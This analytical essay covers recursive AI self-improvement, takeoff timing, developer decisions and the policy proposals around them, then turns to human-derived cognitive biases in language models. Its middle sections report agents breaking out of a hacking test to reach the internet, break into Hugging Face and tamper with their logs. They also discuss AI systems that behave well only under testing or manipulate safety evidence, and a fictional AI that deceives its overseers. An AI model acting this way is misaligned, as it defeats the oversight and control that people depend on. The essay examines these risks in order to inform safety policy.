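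Data may also run short, because the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. Training on problems whose answers can be checked avoids part of this shortage. AI research suits this method well, because an agent can change a training program and measure whether the new version learns faster. An AI learning biology may have to wait for laboratory results. The loop could therefore run quickly in programming and mathematics while other abilities lag.

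Tasks that AI can't yet do would also delay everything that depends on them. In one theoretical analysis, automation can overcome these delays if it spreads fast enough across both software and hardware research, but there is no good data on which tasks will be hard to automate.

Training limits generation time most directly, since a large run can take three months or more. Developers could reduce this delay by improving one model repeatedly after pretraining, or by making training more efficient so that a given level of ability takes less time to reach. Chan and colleagues find no direct evidence on how far either method could go.

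### What measurements show so far

The best evidence of a speed-up comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to examine its internal data for eleven weeks. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concludes that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

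The main measurement, an index of benchmark scores, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

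Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

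In informal polls, Anthropic staff said the latest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considered these answers very weak evidence. Still, if researchers spend much of their time waiting for compute and training runs, one would expect a large gap between individual and company-wide speed. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion and changed its mind several times during the review.

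A doubling of speed does not show that the exponent is above 1. People still direct the work at Anthropic, so the equation for full automation does not yet apply. A one-time boost from good coding tools would also produce a similar jump. Ord points out more generally that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an eventual asymptote, because that depends on what happens later.

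METR's other well-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR (2026) reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Chan and colleagues put the doubling time since 2024 at about three months. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR that the abilities that matter for AI research were still improving quickly but were getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

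The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid an analysis of METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Epoch AI also finds an acceleration on several measures, starting around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024.

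But both trends are based largely on programming and mathematics. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing what to measure is a large part of research, so this is a serious gap for a system meant to run the loop alone. Ord adds that an infinite time horizon would mean only perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, which a system could achieve without being creative or learning quickly.

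In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks overstate what AI does in ordinary research work. He cites internal OpenAI data in which the length of real tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than predicted by extrapolating METR's chart.

Google DeepMind has given differing accounts of how much AI speeds up its own progress. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. It credited one new model's unusually strong score to more compute and investment. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported. The October report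 deserves more weight for the period it covers because it is based on a measured trend, unlike the interview, but things may have changed since.

### How much time between rounds

Even a takeoff that lasts years rather than a weekend could bring very fast progress. The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI able to accelerate research could drive a century of technological progress in just a few years. Ord likewise warns that a steady tenfold speed-up, though not an explosion in the mathematical sense, would produce a decade of progress every year.

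The minimum generation time gives people a chance, which the smooth curve leaves out, to test each finished system before it helps build its successor. In the worked example, the gaps between rounds shrink from two years to three months and then stay there. But if each round brings a bigger jump than the last, people have more new behaviour to test in the same three months. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, worries that the gaps will also keep shrinking, so that each new model gets less checking than the one before.

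People might not notice the acceleration in time either. Li and colleagues calculated how soon an ideal observer could tell an accelerating loop from steady growth, with a 5% chance of error. If progress comes in many 1% improvements, the observer can tell after about 6.6 months on average, ten months before progress in the model becomes infinite. If it comes in doublings, the observer needs about 17 months and has less than two left. Real observers would find this harder, because the ideal observer sees every improvement as it arrives and knows in advance what an acceleration would look like. Anthropic said in August 2026 that its models had not reached its own early warning threshold for accelerating research, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that they already had.

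Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express, or one every month or two. Training runs can overlap, so the generation time may be longer than the interval between finished models. But METR's review lasted eleven weeks, and Anthropic finished at least one new model during that time, probably two. In a three-month round, a review of that length would leave about two weeks to act on the findings.

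## Takeoff as a series of decisions

Having two weeks to act on a finding helps only if somebody is free to act. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, thinks developers and governments are free to act. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the risk of disaster from building AI depends heavily on what they choose, and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. His company makes money from AI, so he has an interest in believing this, but his view can be tested against particular choices.

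### Three conditions

A takeoff is decision-contingent to the extent that it meets three conditions:

1. A choice exists, meaning that at some point more than one course is technically possible.
2. Somebody could realistically choose otherwise.
3. The choice changes how fast the takeoff goes or how it ends.

It is usually harder to show that an option is realistic than that it exists, since a developer can always leave the computers off. The best evidence of realism is a precedent, where someone with similar rivals and investors has already taken the option. Without a precedent, one can compare what the decision-makers would give up with what they have given up before. An option isn't realistic if it would bankrupt the company or if the board would reverse it within a week.

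A choice may also be free and still make no difference to the outcome. If a company declines to train a model and a rival trains an equally capable one two months later, the decision has only delayed that capability by two months. Whether the delay changes the outcome depends on what people do with the time.

The same takeoff can meet these conditions for some choices but not others. For example, developers might have no realistic way to stop but still have plenty of freedom to choose what they train their models to do.

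### The choices in one generation

In making one generation of AI, a developer decides, roughly in this order:

1. what data to train the model on
2. what behaviour to reward in later training
3. how much computing power to give to research led by AI
4. how to test the model, and who does the testing
5. whether its own staff and AI agents may use the model
6. whether to release it, and in what form
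7. whether and when to begin the next generation

The data and the rewards also strongly influence which human errors the model picks up. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the Chinese company Moonshot took an unusual step in 2026. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model and from the practice tasks on which the model earned rewards, but kept general programming. The model then scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%. The failure rate therefore doubled from 9.5% to 19%.

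This is unusually good evidence that a choice changed a result, because Moonshot had a version to compare with. But the effect was small relative to the progress between generations. The previous model had scored 33%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), so Moonshot's choice removed about a sixth of the gain that the new generation would otherwise have made.

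Moonshot had a particular reason to act early because it planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone could download and run the model. A company that offers a model only through its own website can quickly withdraw it or add a safeguard, but once copies of the weights have spread, the developer can do very little about them. Leaving material out of training is one of the few protections that remain in downloaded copies, although a determined user can retrain the model on that material.

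Choices about how to use computing power get less attention. The same chips can serve customers, run experiments, train the next model or run AI systems that do research. Chan and colleagues want companies to disclose how they divide their research spending among people, experiments and AI labour, because outsiders need these figures to estimate the strength of the self-improvement loop.

Testing can itself be dangerous. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which OpenAI had about 1,200 agents work on hacking tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring developers to run some of these tests on networks with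 no outside connection.

AI companies usually use a model internally before releasing it to the public, and by the time of release it may already be helping to build its successor. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successor, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, recommends waiting 60 to 90 days.

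A waiting period of this kind sets a minimum generation time by rule. If three-month rounds ran strictly one after another, a 14-day wait would lengthen each by about 15%, and a 90-day wait would nearly double it. The actual slowdown is smaller, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. Growth could still be very fast with a fixed delay, as in Li and colleagues' model.

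### Fast takeoffs that people can stop, and slow ones they can't

A takeoff could last six months and happen entirely in one company's data centres, with permission to continue expiring every two weeks unless a committee renews it. The committee would make 13 decisions in that time, and the work would stop if its members couldn't agree. Although this takeoff would be fast, it could depend on decisions far more than one that lasts decades.

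The best-known example of a fast takeoff that depends on a decision is *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025. In it, an American company called OpenBrain automates its own research and goes from AI that programs better than any human to AI close to superintelligence in less than a year. Its safety staff then find signs that the newest system, Agent-4, is deceiving them, and somebody leaks this to the press. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with a Chinese rival only a couple of months behind.

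In one ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4 after superficial fixes. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4, people come to trust it, and within a few years AI kills nearly everyone. In the other ending, the committee cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate. Investigators catch the system lying and shut it down. They then start again from an older model and build systems whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, though a very small group ends up with enormous power.

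The technology is the same in both versions until the committee meets. Both endings are fictional, so the story shows how a fast takeoff could depend on a decision but is little evidence of how likely that is. The good ending also needs a lot to go right. Staff have to find the evidence in time, someone has to leak it, the company's lead has to be large enough to allow the delay, and a few months have to be enough to make the next system safe.

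A slow takeoff can leave people with less choice. Suppose two companies are many years from superintelligence, and every year each decides whether to pause for a safety review or continue. One company's payoffs might look like this, with higher numbers better, and the rival's are the same with the roles reversed:

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Company pauses** | 3 | 0 |
| **Company continues** | 4 | 1 |

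Each company does better by continuing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore continue and get 1, although both would prefer 3. They face this choice every year, and either would do worse by choosing differently on its own.

Repeating the game can give each company a reason to pause. Suppose each company pauses until the other continues, and then continues in every later round. Let *p* be the chance, after any round, that there will be another. Pausing every time is worth 3/(1 − *p*) in total, while continuing is worth 4 now and 1 in every later round, or 4 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Pausing is at least as good when *p* is 1/3 or more. If continuing alone is worth 10 instead of 4, *p* has to be at least 7/9, or about 78%.

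One way a gradual takeoff makes restraint easier is that companies expecting many more rounds have something to lose by breaking a deal. This works only if each company can see what the others did. The deal also gets weaker near the end, when one more generation might give the winner a permanent advantage and leave no later round in which to punish it.

### Anthropic's threshold

A developer can also make some of its decisions before the pressure is greatest. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons probably related to automation.

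A dramatic acceleration means that Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without much help from AI. The rate must also be at least twice the fastest that the company has sustained over at least three model generations without that help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

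This test is stricter than it may sound. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, the overall gain is ninefold. At double that rate, one year has to bring two normal years of progress, which is 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the three versions of Anthropic's securities filing. In October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had happened before. In November it based its conclusion that it had met the threshold on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models.

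Allowing for expectations makes sense because benchmark results come in only after the research that produced them. The August figures were close to a doubling. Anthropic publicly put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own numbers in the unredacted report. A company that had to observe a full doubling could spend months arguing over a gap that small while the next model was already in training.

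But expectations are harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, or how much acceleration it expected and when. METR could not publish the company's forecasts either, so outsiders have to take the determination largely on trust.

Under its policy, Anthropic now plans to do ambitious security research. It also plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It plans to assess its models' behaviour more systematically, and to become better than the outside hackers it pays at finding ways around its safeguards. It will publish reports on its progress, and at least one outside expert will review them. The plan does not list a pause in training.

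Anthropic recommends much stricter measures for the whole industry. For example, a developer at this threshold should be able to argue convincingly that even its own chief executive couldn't use its models to cause a catastrophe. But the company says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own. An earlier version of the policy committed it to reducing the risks from its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic abandoned that approach, arguing that if careful companies stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace of development.

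So meeting the threshold gives the company more to monitor and report, and leaves it free to decide whether to continue.

### How much freedom competition leaves

Anthropic's explanation for changing its policy is also the main objection to the view that a takeoff depends on developers' decisions. If rivals will build the next system anyway, a developer's choices may make no practical difference. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interpreted the company's October filing along these lines, to mean that Anthropic would not slow frontier development on its own and expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to get AI to improve AI.

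Yet Anthropic has slowed down somewhat on its own. It moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If so, six weeks uses up between a ninth and a quarter of the lead over China. According to Global News, Anthropic has also postponed full internal use of one model and paused general release of new frontier models.

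Outsiders have reason to be sceptical. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that both the original start date and the new one come from Anthropic, which alone decides when the work is good enough to resume. The company also decides what counts as safety research, which is exempt from its 14-day wait. Its October filing had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, so the November finding that it had met its threshold can't have been the original reason for the delay. Still, a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, and even this critic believes Anthropic postponed something.

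The waiting periods roughly show how much competition narrows the choice. Amodei wants 60 to 90 days, but his company adopted 14, about a fifth of the midpoint, which he has said may increase. Global News attributes the difference to the pressure to satisfy investors and keep up with rivals. The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors evidently didn't panic, but Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors like delays.

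These cases suggest that restraint is harder under competition but still possible. A developer can realistically filter its data or accept a six-week delay, but none of these cases shows that it could stop for two years. The benefits of smaller steps may also be temporary. If another company publishes an equally capable model without removing the hacking material, Moonshot's filtering will have made little difference to how easily criminals can get such a tool.

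Amodei thinks a general halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible. That promise is hard to reconcile with the argument in the company's policy that stopping alone would let less careful developers take the lead. If that argument is right, it applies even if Anthropic has lost faith in its own methods.

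### Ten checks, or the same check ten times

More rounds give people more chances to find a fault, but how much that helps depends on whether the checks fail for different reasons. Suppose ten successive generations all have the same dangerous fault, and developers test each generation with a 20% chance of catching it. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one catches the fault is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%.

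If all ten tests have the same blind spot, a fault that gets past one will get past all of them, so ten tests catch 20% of faults, the same as one. Real tests probably fall in between. For example, half of all faults might be invisible to every test, while each test catches the other half 40% of the time. One test then catches 20% of all faults and ten catch just under 50%, but a thousand more would hardly improve on that.

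A system that behaves well only while it is weak creates this kind of blind spot. If it recognises when people are testing it and behaves well during those tests, every test will give a reassuring result, and the long record of good results will be misleading. Tests that all rely on the same transcripts have a similar weakness, because an agent could alter its records, as some have tried to do.

Developers can respond by using different kinds of checks. One team might examine a model's internal computations instead of its answers. Another might deliberately train a model with a hidden fault, then test the checks by seeing whether colleagues can find it. Anthropic plans to use internal examination and adversarial testing to assess its own auditing methods. A much more capable model could still fool everyone in some new way, but these methods make it less likely that one trick would defeat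 every check.

Developers also have to act on the faults they find. If they act on only half, the chance that each independent check leads to a repair falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and the chance that a fault is fixed within ten rounds falls from 89% to about 65%. A company in a tight race may be most tempted to ignore the faults that would take longest to fix.

People may also take less care over small steps than over one large one. If a company were about to turn on a machine that it expected to be far smarter than any human, its staff would presumably be terrified and check everything. They may check the tenth in a series of small upgrades less carefully. If one large step, taken with great care, has a 10% chance of disaster, ten small steps at 2% each are riskier, with a combined chance of about 18%. To match the single step's overall risk, each small step would need a risk of about 1%.

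Comparing each model only with the one before makes this problem worse, because each difference on its own may not look alarming. Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold one day after publishing an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. Anthropic called the assessment's conclusion uncertain, but both judgements may be right, because the statement to investors concerns the trend and the assessment concerns a single model. A company that looked only at individual models could have missed the change. Anthropic's test partly avoids this problem by comparing progress with a period before AI contributed much, so the standard doesn't rise as progress accelerates.

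### When AI systems make the choices

AI is also taking over more of the work in which these decisions arise. Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. Anthropic based this estimate on ratings by its own models. AI's share of the company's approved code rose from the low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

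At Google DeepMind, people still steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes, according to an October 2026 report by Decrypt. The remaining 12% or so isn't comparable with Anthropic's 26%, because Google DeepMind counted code changes and Anthropic estimated shares of research work. Both figures show that people remained heavily involved, and Anthropic's shows how quickly that can change.

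Neither figure measures who makes the decisions. An AI system can write nearly all of a company's code while people still decide whether to train the next model. People can also keep the formal right to decide but lose most of their ability to use it. If AI designs the tests, runs them and summarises the results, a manager who approves a release may be unable to check the summary independently. Anthropic anticipates this in its policy, which recommends that developers at its threshold consider whether AI systems have manipulated much of the evidence about their own safety.

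Chan and colleagues warn that people who take less part in the research could lose both the opportunities and the expertise to spot problems. A committee could still vote on each new model, but its members would understand less every year about what they were voting on. Ord warns that a single AI with bad aims could deliberately corrupt all its successors. Humans might then have many more chances to reject a new model without ever seeing a reason to do so.

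People keep meaningful control of a decision if they have some evidence that did not come from the AI under review, understand it well enough to refuse, and can enforce their refusal. Using a different AI system as a reviewer may help, but two models trained on similar data could miss the same problems. Companies could also let AI do most of the research while people keep control of a few important decisions, such as what to reward and when to start the next generation. This would slow the work much less than having people check every line of code.

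### Proposals for keeping the choices open

Outsiders can't influence a decision they don't know about, and the most important uses of AI in research happen inside companies. Chan and colleagues argue that existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover these uses or don't specify what to measure. They suggest that companies tell governments and independent auditors how much AI contributes to research, how fast progress is, how they decide to expand internal use, and what has gone wrong. Ord would also have companies report generation times, especially for pretraining and training on checkable answers.

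Reports alone may be too easy for companies to shape. Chan and colleagues also propose that outside experts evaluate systems before internal use, or work inside the companies, as American nuclear regulators station inspectors at power plants. Amodei calls for embedded evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some. The value of such evaluators depends on whether they can publish what they find, and Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could publish.

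Other proposals would make it more realistic for developers to slow down. Chan and colleagues recommend preparing ways to verify that companies and countries are keeping to an agreement, and increasing oversight of data centres. They also want countries to reduce the risk of war by sharing information about incidents and clarifying how they would deter one another from scaling up automated research.

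The two-company example shows why enforcement matters. If a penalty cuts the payoff for continuing alone from 4 to 2, a company does better to pause when its rival pauses, but it still does better to continue if it expects the rival to continue. Both companies therefore need the penalty and some way to know that the other has stopped.

Governments could also limit the self-improvement loop directly. Ord lists close monitoring, meaningful human control, monthly limits on capability increases, compulsory pauses at certain levels, and bans on some approaches. Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider allowing further development only with adequate safety measures, and prepare ways to pause particular research jobs in a data centre. Amodei wants to block the training or release of models past certain thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

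A monthly limit on capability would be hard to enforce, because nobody can measure capability precisely. METR's estimates of the acceleration at Anthropic varied so widely that a regulator would reach opposite conclusions at the two ends of the range. Ord notes that when the loop is near its critical values, small differences can completely change its course. Waiting periods are easier to check, since an inspector needs only the dates and a reliable record of which models did which work. Companies could still disguise capability research as safety research, though.

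Governments would need to prepare most of this before an intelligence explosion began. Passing a law can take years, and a regulator that started hiring engineers after the first alarming result might miss several generations of AI. Chan and colleagues recommend drawing up emergency plans and speeding up institutions in advance, and having stronger measures ready to use when the evidence warrants them. They also warn about giving governments the power to pause research. An official with that power could pause every company except a favoured one, and a badly designed limit might then concentrate control of the most capable AI more than a race would have.

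## What a human-derived bias is and how training puts it into a model

Researchers need a standard to measure a model's answers against to find the human errors it picks up from its training data and rewards. Without one, they can't distinguish a biased answer from one they simply didn't expect.

### Two standards of good judgement

Economists usually divide rationality into beliefs and choices, and *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) applies a standard for each to language models. Rational beliefs follow Bayes' law, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. Rational choices maximise expected utility, which means scoring each possible outcome by how good it is, multiplying each score by the outcome's probability, and picking the option with the highest total.

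Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but also comes back positive for 9% of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, about 9 sick and 89 healthy ones will test positive, so by Bayes' law, someone who tests positive has roughly a 9% chance of being ill. Someone who puts the chance at 90% has ignored how rare the disease is, an error psychologists call base-rate neglect.

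Expected utility is more permissive because it lets people want anything as long as their choices are consistent. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published a pair of questions showing that most people make inconsistent choices.

In the first question, a person receives $1,000 and then chooses between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. In the second, the person receives $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. The sure option leaves $1,500 in both questions, and the gamble leaves either $1,000 or $2,000. Yet 84% of people took the sure option in the first question, while 69% of a different group gambled in the second. If the two groups were alike, at least 53% of people would take the sure option in the first question and gamble in the second.

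A taste for or against risk can't justify the switch. Let *u*(*x*) be the utility of ending up *x* dollars richer. In both questions, the sure option is better exactly when *u*(1,500) is greater than ½*u*(1,000) + ½*u*(2,000). So someone who dislikes risk should take the sure option both times, and someone who enjoys it should gamble both times. Only a person who found the two options equal could reasonably switch.

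Kahneman and Tversky (1984) explained the switch by proposing that people judge outcomes as gains and losses rather than as levels of total wealth. Gaining a second $500 feels less good than gaining the first, so a sure $500 looks better than an even chance of $1,000. Losing a second $500 also hurts less than losing the first, so an even chance of losing $1,000 looks better than a sure loss of $500.

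Bini and colleagues classify a model's answers as rational, human-like or neither. Applied to this pair of questions, the classification looks like this:

| First question | Second question | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Sure option | Sure option | Rational, averse to risk |
| Gamble | Gamble | Rational, fond of risk |
| Sure option | Gamble | Inconsistent in the human direction |
| Gamble | Sure option | Inconsistent in the opposite direction |

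### Errors, prejudices and values

A belief bias is a systematic error about what is true or probable, such as base-rate neglect. (Psychologists also use the term more narrowly, for accepting a bad argument because its conclusion sounds right.) A preference bias is a pattern of choice that violates a standard of consistency, such as switching choices between Kahneman and Tversky's two questions.

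Social prejudice needs its own standard, which is usually that a judgement should stay the same if only the person's group changes. Some prejudices are also belief biases, such as an inflated estimate of how often members of a group commit crimes. But a model could have all the statistics right and still treat a job applicant unfairly by judging her by her group's statistics. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) note in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that researchers broadly agree that social stereotypes should be reduced, but have hardly discussed whether mental shortcuts should be too.

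Values are leanings that probability theory and expected utility can't be used to call right or wrong, such as how much weight to give liberty relative to safety. A model that leans one way has not made a mistake in the sense used here. It may still break another standard, such as impartiality, if it excuses one country for an act it condemns in another.

### A test for human-derived bias

To call a bias human-derived is to make a claim about its cause, and a resemblance to human errors is not enough to establish that. From here on, a bias counts as human-derived only if it meets both of these conditions:

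1. It runs in the same direction as the bias that people show.
2. It changes when developers change the human text or human ratings that they train the model on.

Some model errors are clearly not human-derived. Models have had trouble counting the letter *r* in "strawberry", which few literate adults find hard. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", and so has no direct access to the letters.

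Human and non-human biases can appear in the same experiment. Cheung, Maier and Lieder gave several models moral dilemmas and found that the models preferred inaction to action even more strongly than people do. The models' advice also depended on whether the question was worded so that a given choice meant answering "yes" or "no", a bias that people didn't show, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*.

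Most experiments check only whether a model's bias runs in the same direction as the human bias, because changing the training data and retraining is expensive. A bias that passes only this check is human-like but not necessarily human-derived.

### Hard cases

Risk aversion may be a preference rather than an error. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave models choices such as saving 200 of 600 people for certain or taking a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. Both options save 200 people on average, so the researchers treated the safe choice as a preference.

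When the same outcomes were described as losses, so that the safe option meant 400 people would certainly die, the share of safe choices fell by 27 to 79 percentage points, depending on the model. Llama 4 Maverick had the largest drop, from 84% under the gain wording to 5% under the loss wording. People show a bias in the same direction, but the study did not vary the models' training, so it does not show what caused the bias in the models.

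Some biases may be useful shortcuts. Dentella and colleagues discuss a treatment that a doctor can describe as having 10% mortality or, equivalently, 90% survival. A doctor might choose the positive wording because the alternatives are worse, so a patient who responds to the wording may be picking up real information. A rule of thumb that is right 95% of the time and takes a second can also be better than a calculation that takes an hour. Using the rule is a bias if the standard is the correct answer, but perhaps not if it is the best use of limited time. This defence is weaker for a system that could do the full calculation almost instantly.

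A model's design can make it sensitive to the order of options. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that three models picked the first option in opinion questions about 78% of the time, compared with 37% expected by chance. Order also affects people's answers to surveys, so one could easily mistake this for a human bias.

Most language models are transformers in which each token can draw information only from itself and the tokens before it. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) proved in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* that, under fairly weak assumptions, this rule gives early tokens more influence with each added layer, because later tokens keep passing along the early tokens' content. Other parts of the design favour the most recent tokens. Together, these effects often leave the middle of a text with the least influence, whatever the text is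 about.

This doesn't fully explain the 78%, because a token can influence the model's output without making the model prefer the option it belongs to. Training data can also contribute. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) reports experiments in which the position of useful information in the training sequences affected which positions a model favoured. An order effect should therefore count as human-derived only if someone shows that it changes with the human data.

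Preference training rewards flattery because human raters like answers that agree with them. But *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) found that much of the mechanism is present before any rater is involved. The researchers studied models that switch away from a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, for example when the user writes "I think the answer is B". They looked for the attention heads responsible (attention heads are small components that move information between tokens). In three of the five models, resetting just eight heads to their state without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of the switches.

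When the researchers copied the pretrained model's settings for these heads into the finished assistant, it followed hints about as often as before, so later training had not built the habit into those settings. Fine-tuning a pretrained model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing hints, was enough to make it follow hints in chat. The effect of hints then grew in 12 of 13 comparisons during the final stage of training, which rewards checkable answers rather than human approval.

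Raters therefore can't fully explain this kind of flattery, although human text may still be part of the explanation. The result applies mainly to multiple-choice questions. The same heads play only a modest role when models flatter people in free-form answers, where ratings may matter more.

Some models respond to framing in the opposite way from people. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) describes auctions in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth. The models bid 2.67 too low on average, and describing the payment as a loss increased the shortfall to 3.44. A simple application of loss aversion, the human tendency to mind losses more than equal gains, predicts that the shortfall would shrink.

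Similarly, *LLM economicus?* (2024) found that GPT-4 avoided risk when it faced losses, where people tend to seek it. GPT-4's caution could even be consistent, since an agent can dislike risk in all circumstances. The auction result does show a bias, because the framing changed the bids without changing the payoffs, but the bias isn't human-derived under this test.

### Three ways in

The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) traces cognitive biases to the pretraining text, the architecture, and preference training on ratings from biased people. Only the text and the ratings can produce a human-derived bias.

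A model can learn a prejudice from pretraining text that never states it. If male names appear near the word "philosopher" more often than female names do, the model gets a smaller penalty in training by predicting that philosophers are men. It may pick up attitudes to risk in the same way, since people write about their choices. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) compares models' choices in realistic scenarios with their choices when the same problem is presented as pure mathematics. The choices varied with the kind of gain or loss in the scenario, which suggests that the bias is not only a quirk of calculation.

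Biases that enter during pretraining may also be harder to remove. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked models for random choices, where an unbiased model would vary its answers. When asked for a random popular butterfly, one version of the Olmo-3-7B model named the monarch in all 30 attempts. It also chose the monarch in 93% of everyday scenarios that asked for the same choice in different words, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation. When asked for a random number, it answered 42 in 73% of attempts, but in only 13% when the scenario changed. They call a bias deep if it survives such rewording and shallow if it doesn't.

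Because Olmo's developers published a copy of the model from each stage of training, Vo and colleagues could see when the biases appeared. Deep biases rose from 9.8% of the questions after pretraining to 12.6% after the final stage, while shallow ones rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. Further training to make the answers more varied cut deep biases by 4.5 percentage points and shallow ones by 10.3.

Preference training can add biases through the network that scores the answers. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports on 16 such networks. Twelve significantly preferred sentences with gender stereotypes, twelve preferred occupational stereotypes, and none preferred the reverse of either. On race, seven favoured the stereotype and seven favoured its opposite. A developer who trains a model to earn high scores from such a network may be rewarding some stereotypes and discouraging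 others without knowing it.

The clearest sign that ratings matter comes from two versions of OLMo 3 that went through the same sequence of training stages. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracked whether each version developed a leaning towards harmless options. The leaning rose sharply at the preference stage in the chat version but never appeared in the reasoning version. At that stage, the chat version was trained on rankings of replies to users, while the reasoning version was trained on comparisons that placed a strong model's reasoning above a weak one's. The leaning therefore seems to depend on what the comparisons reward rather than on preference training itself. However, this leaning is a value rather than a bias, and the two versions differ in other ways.

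### Swapping the ingredients

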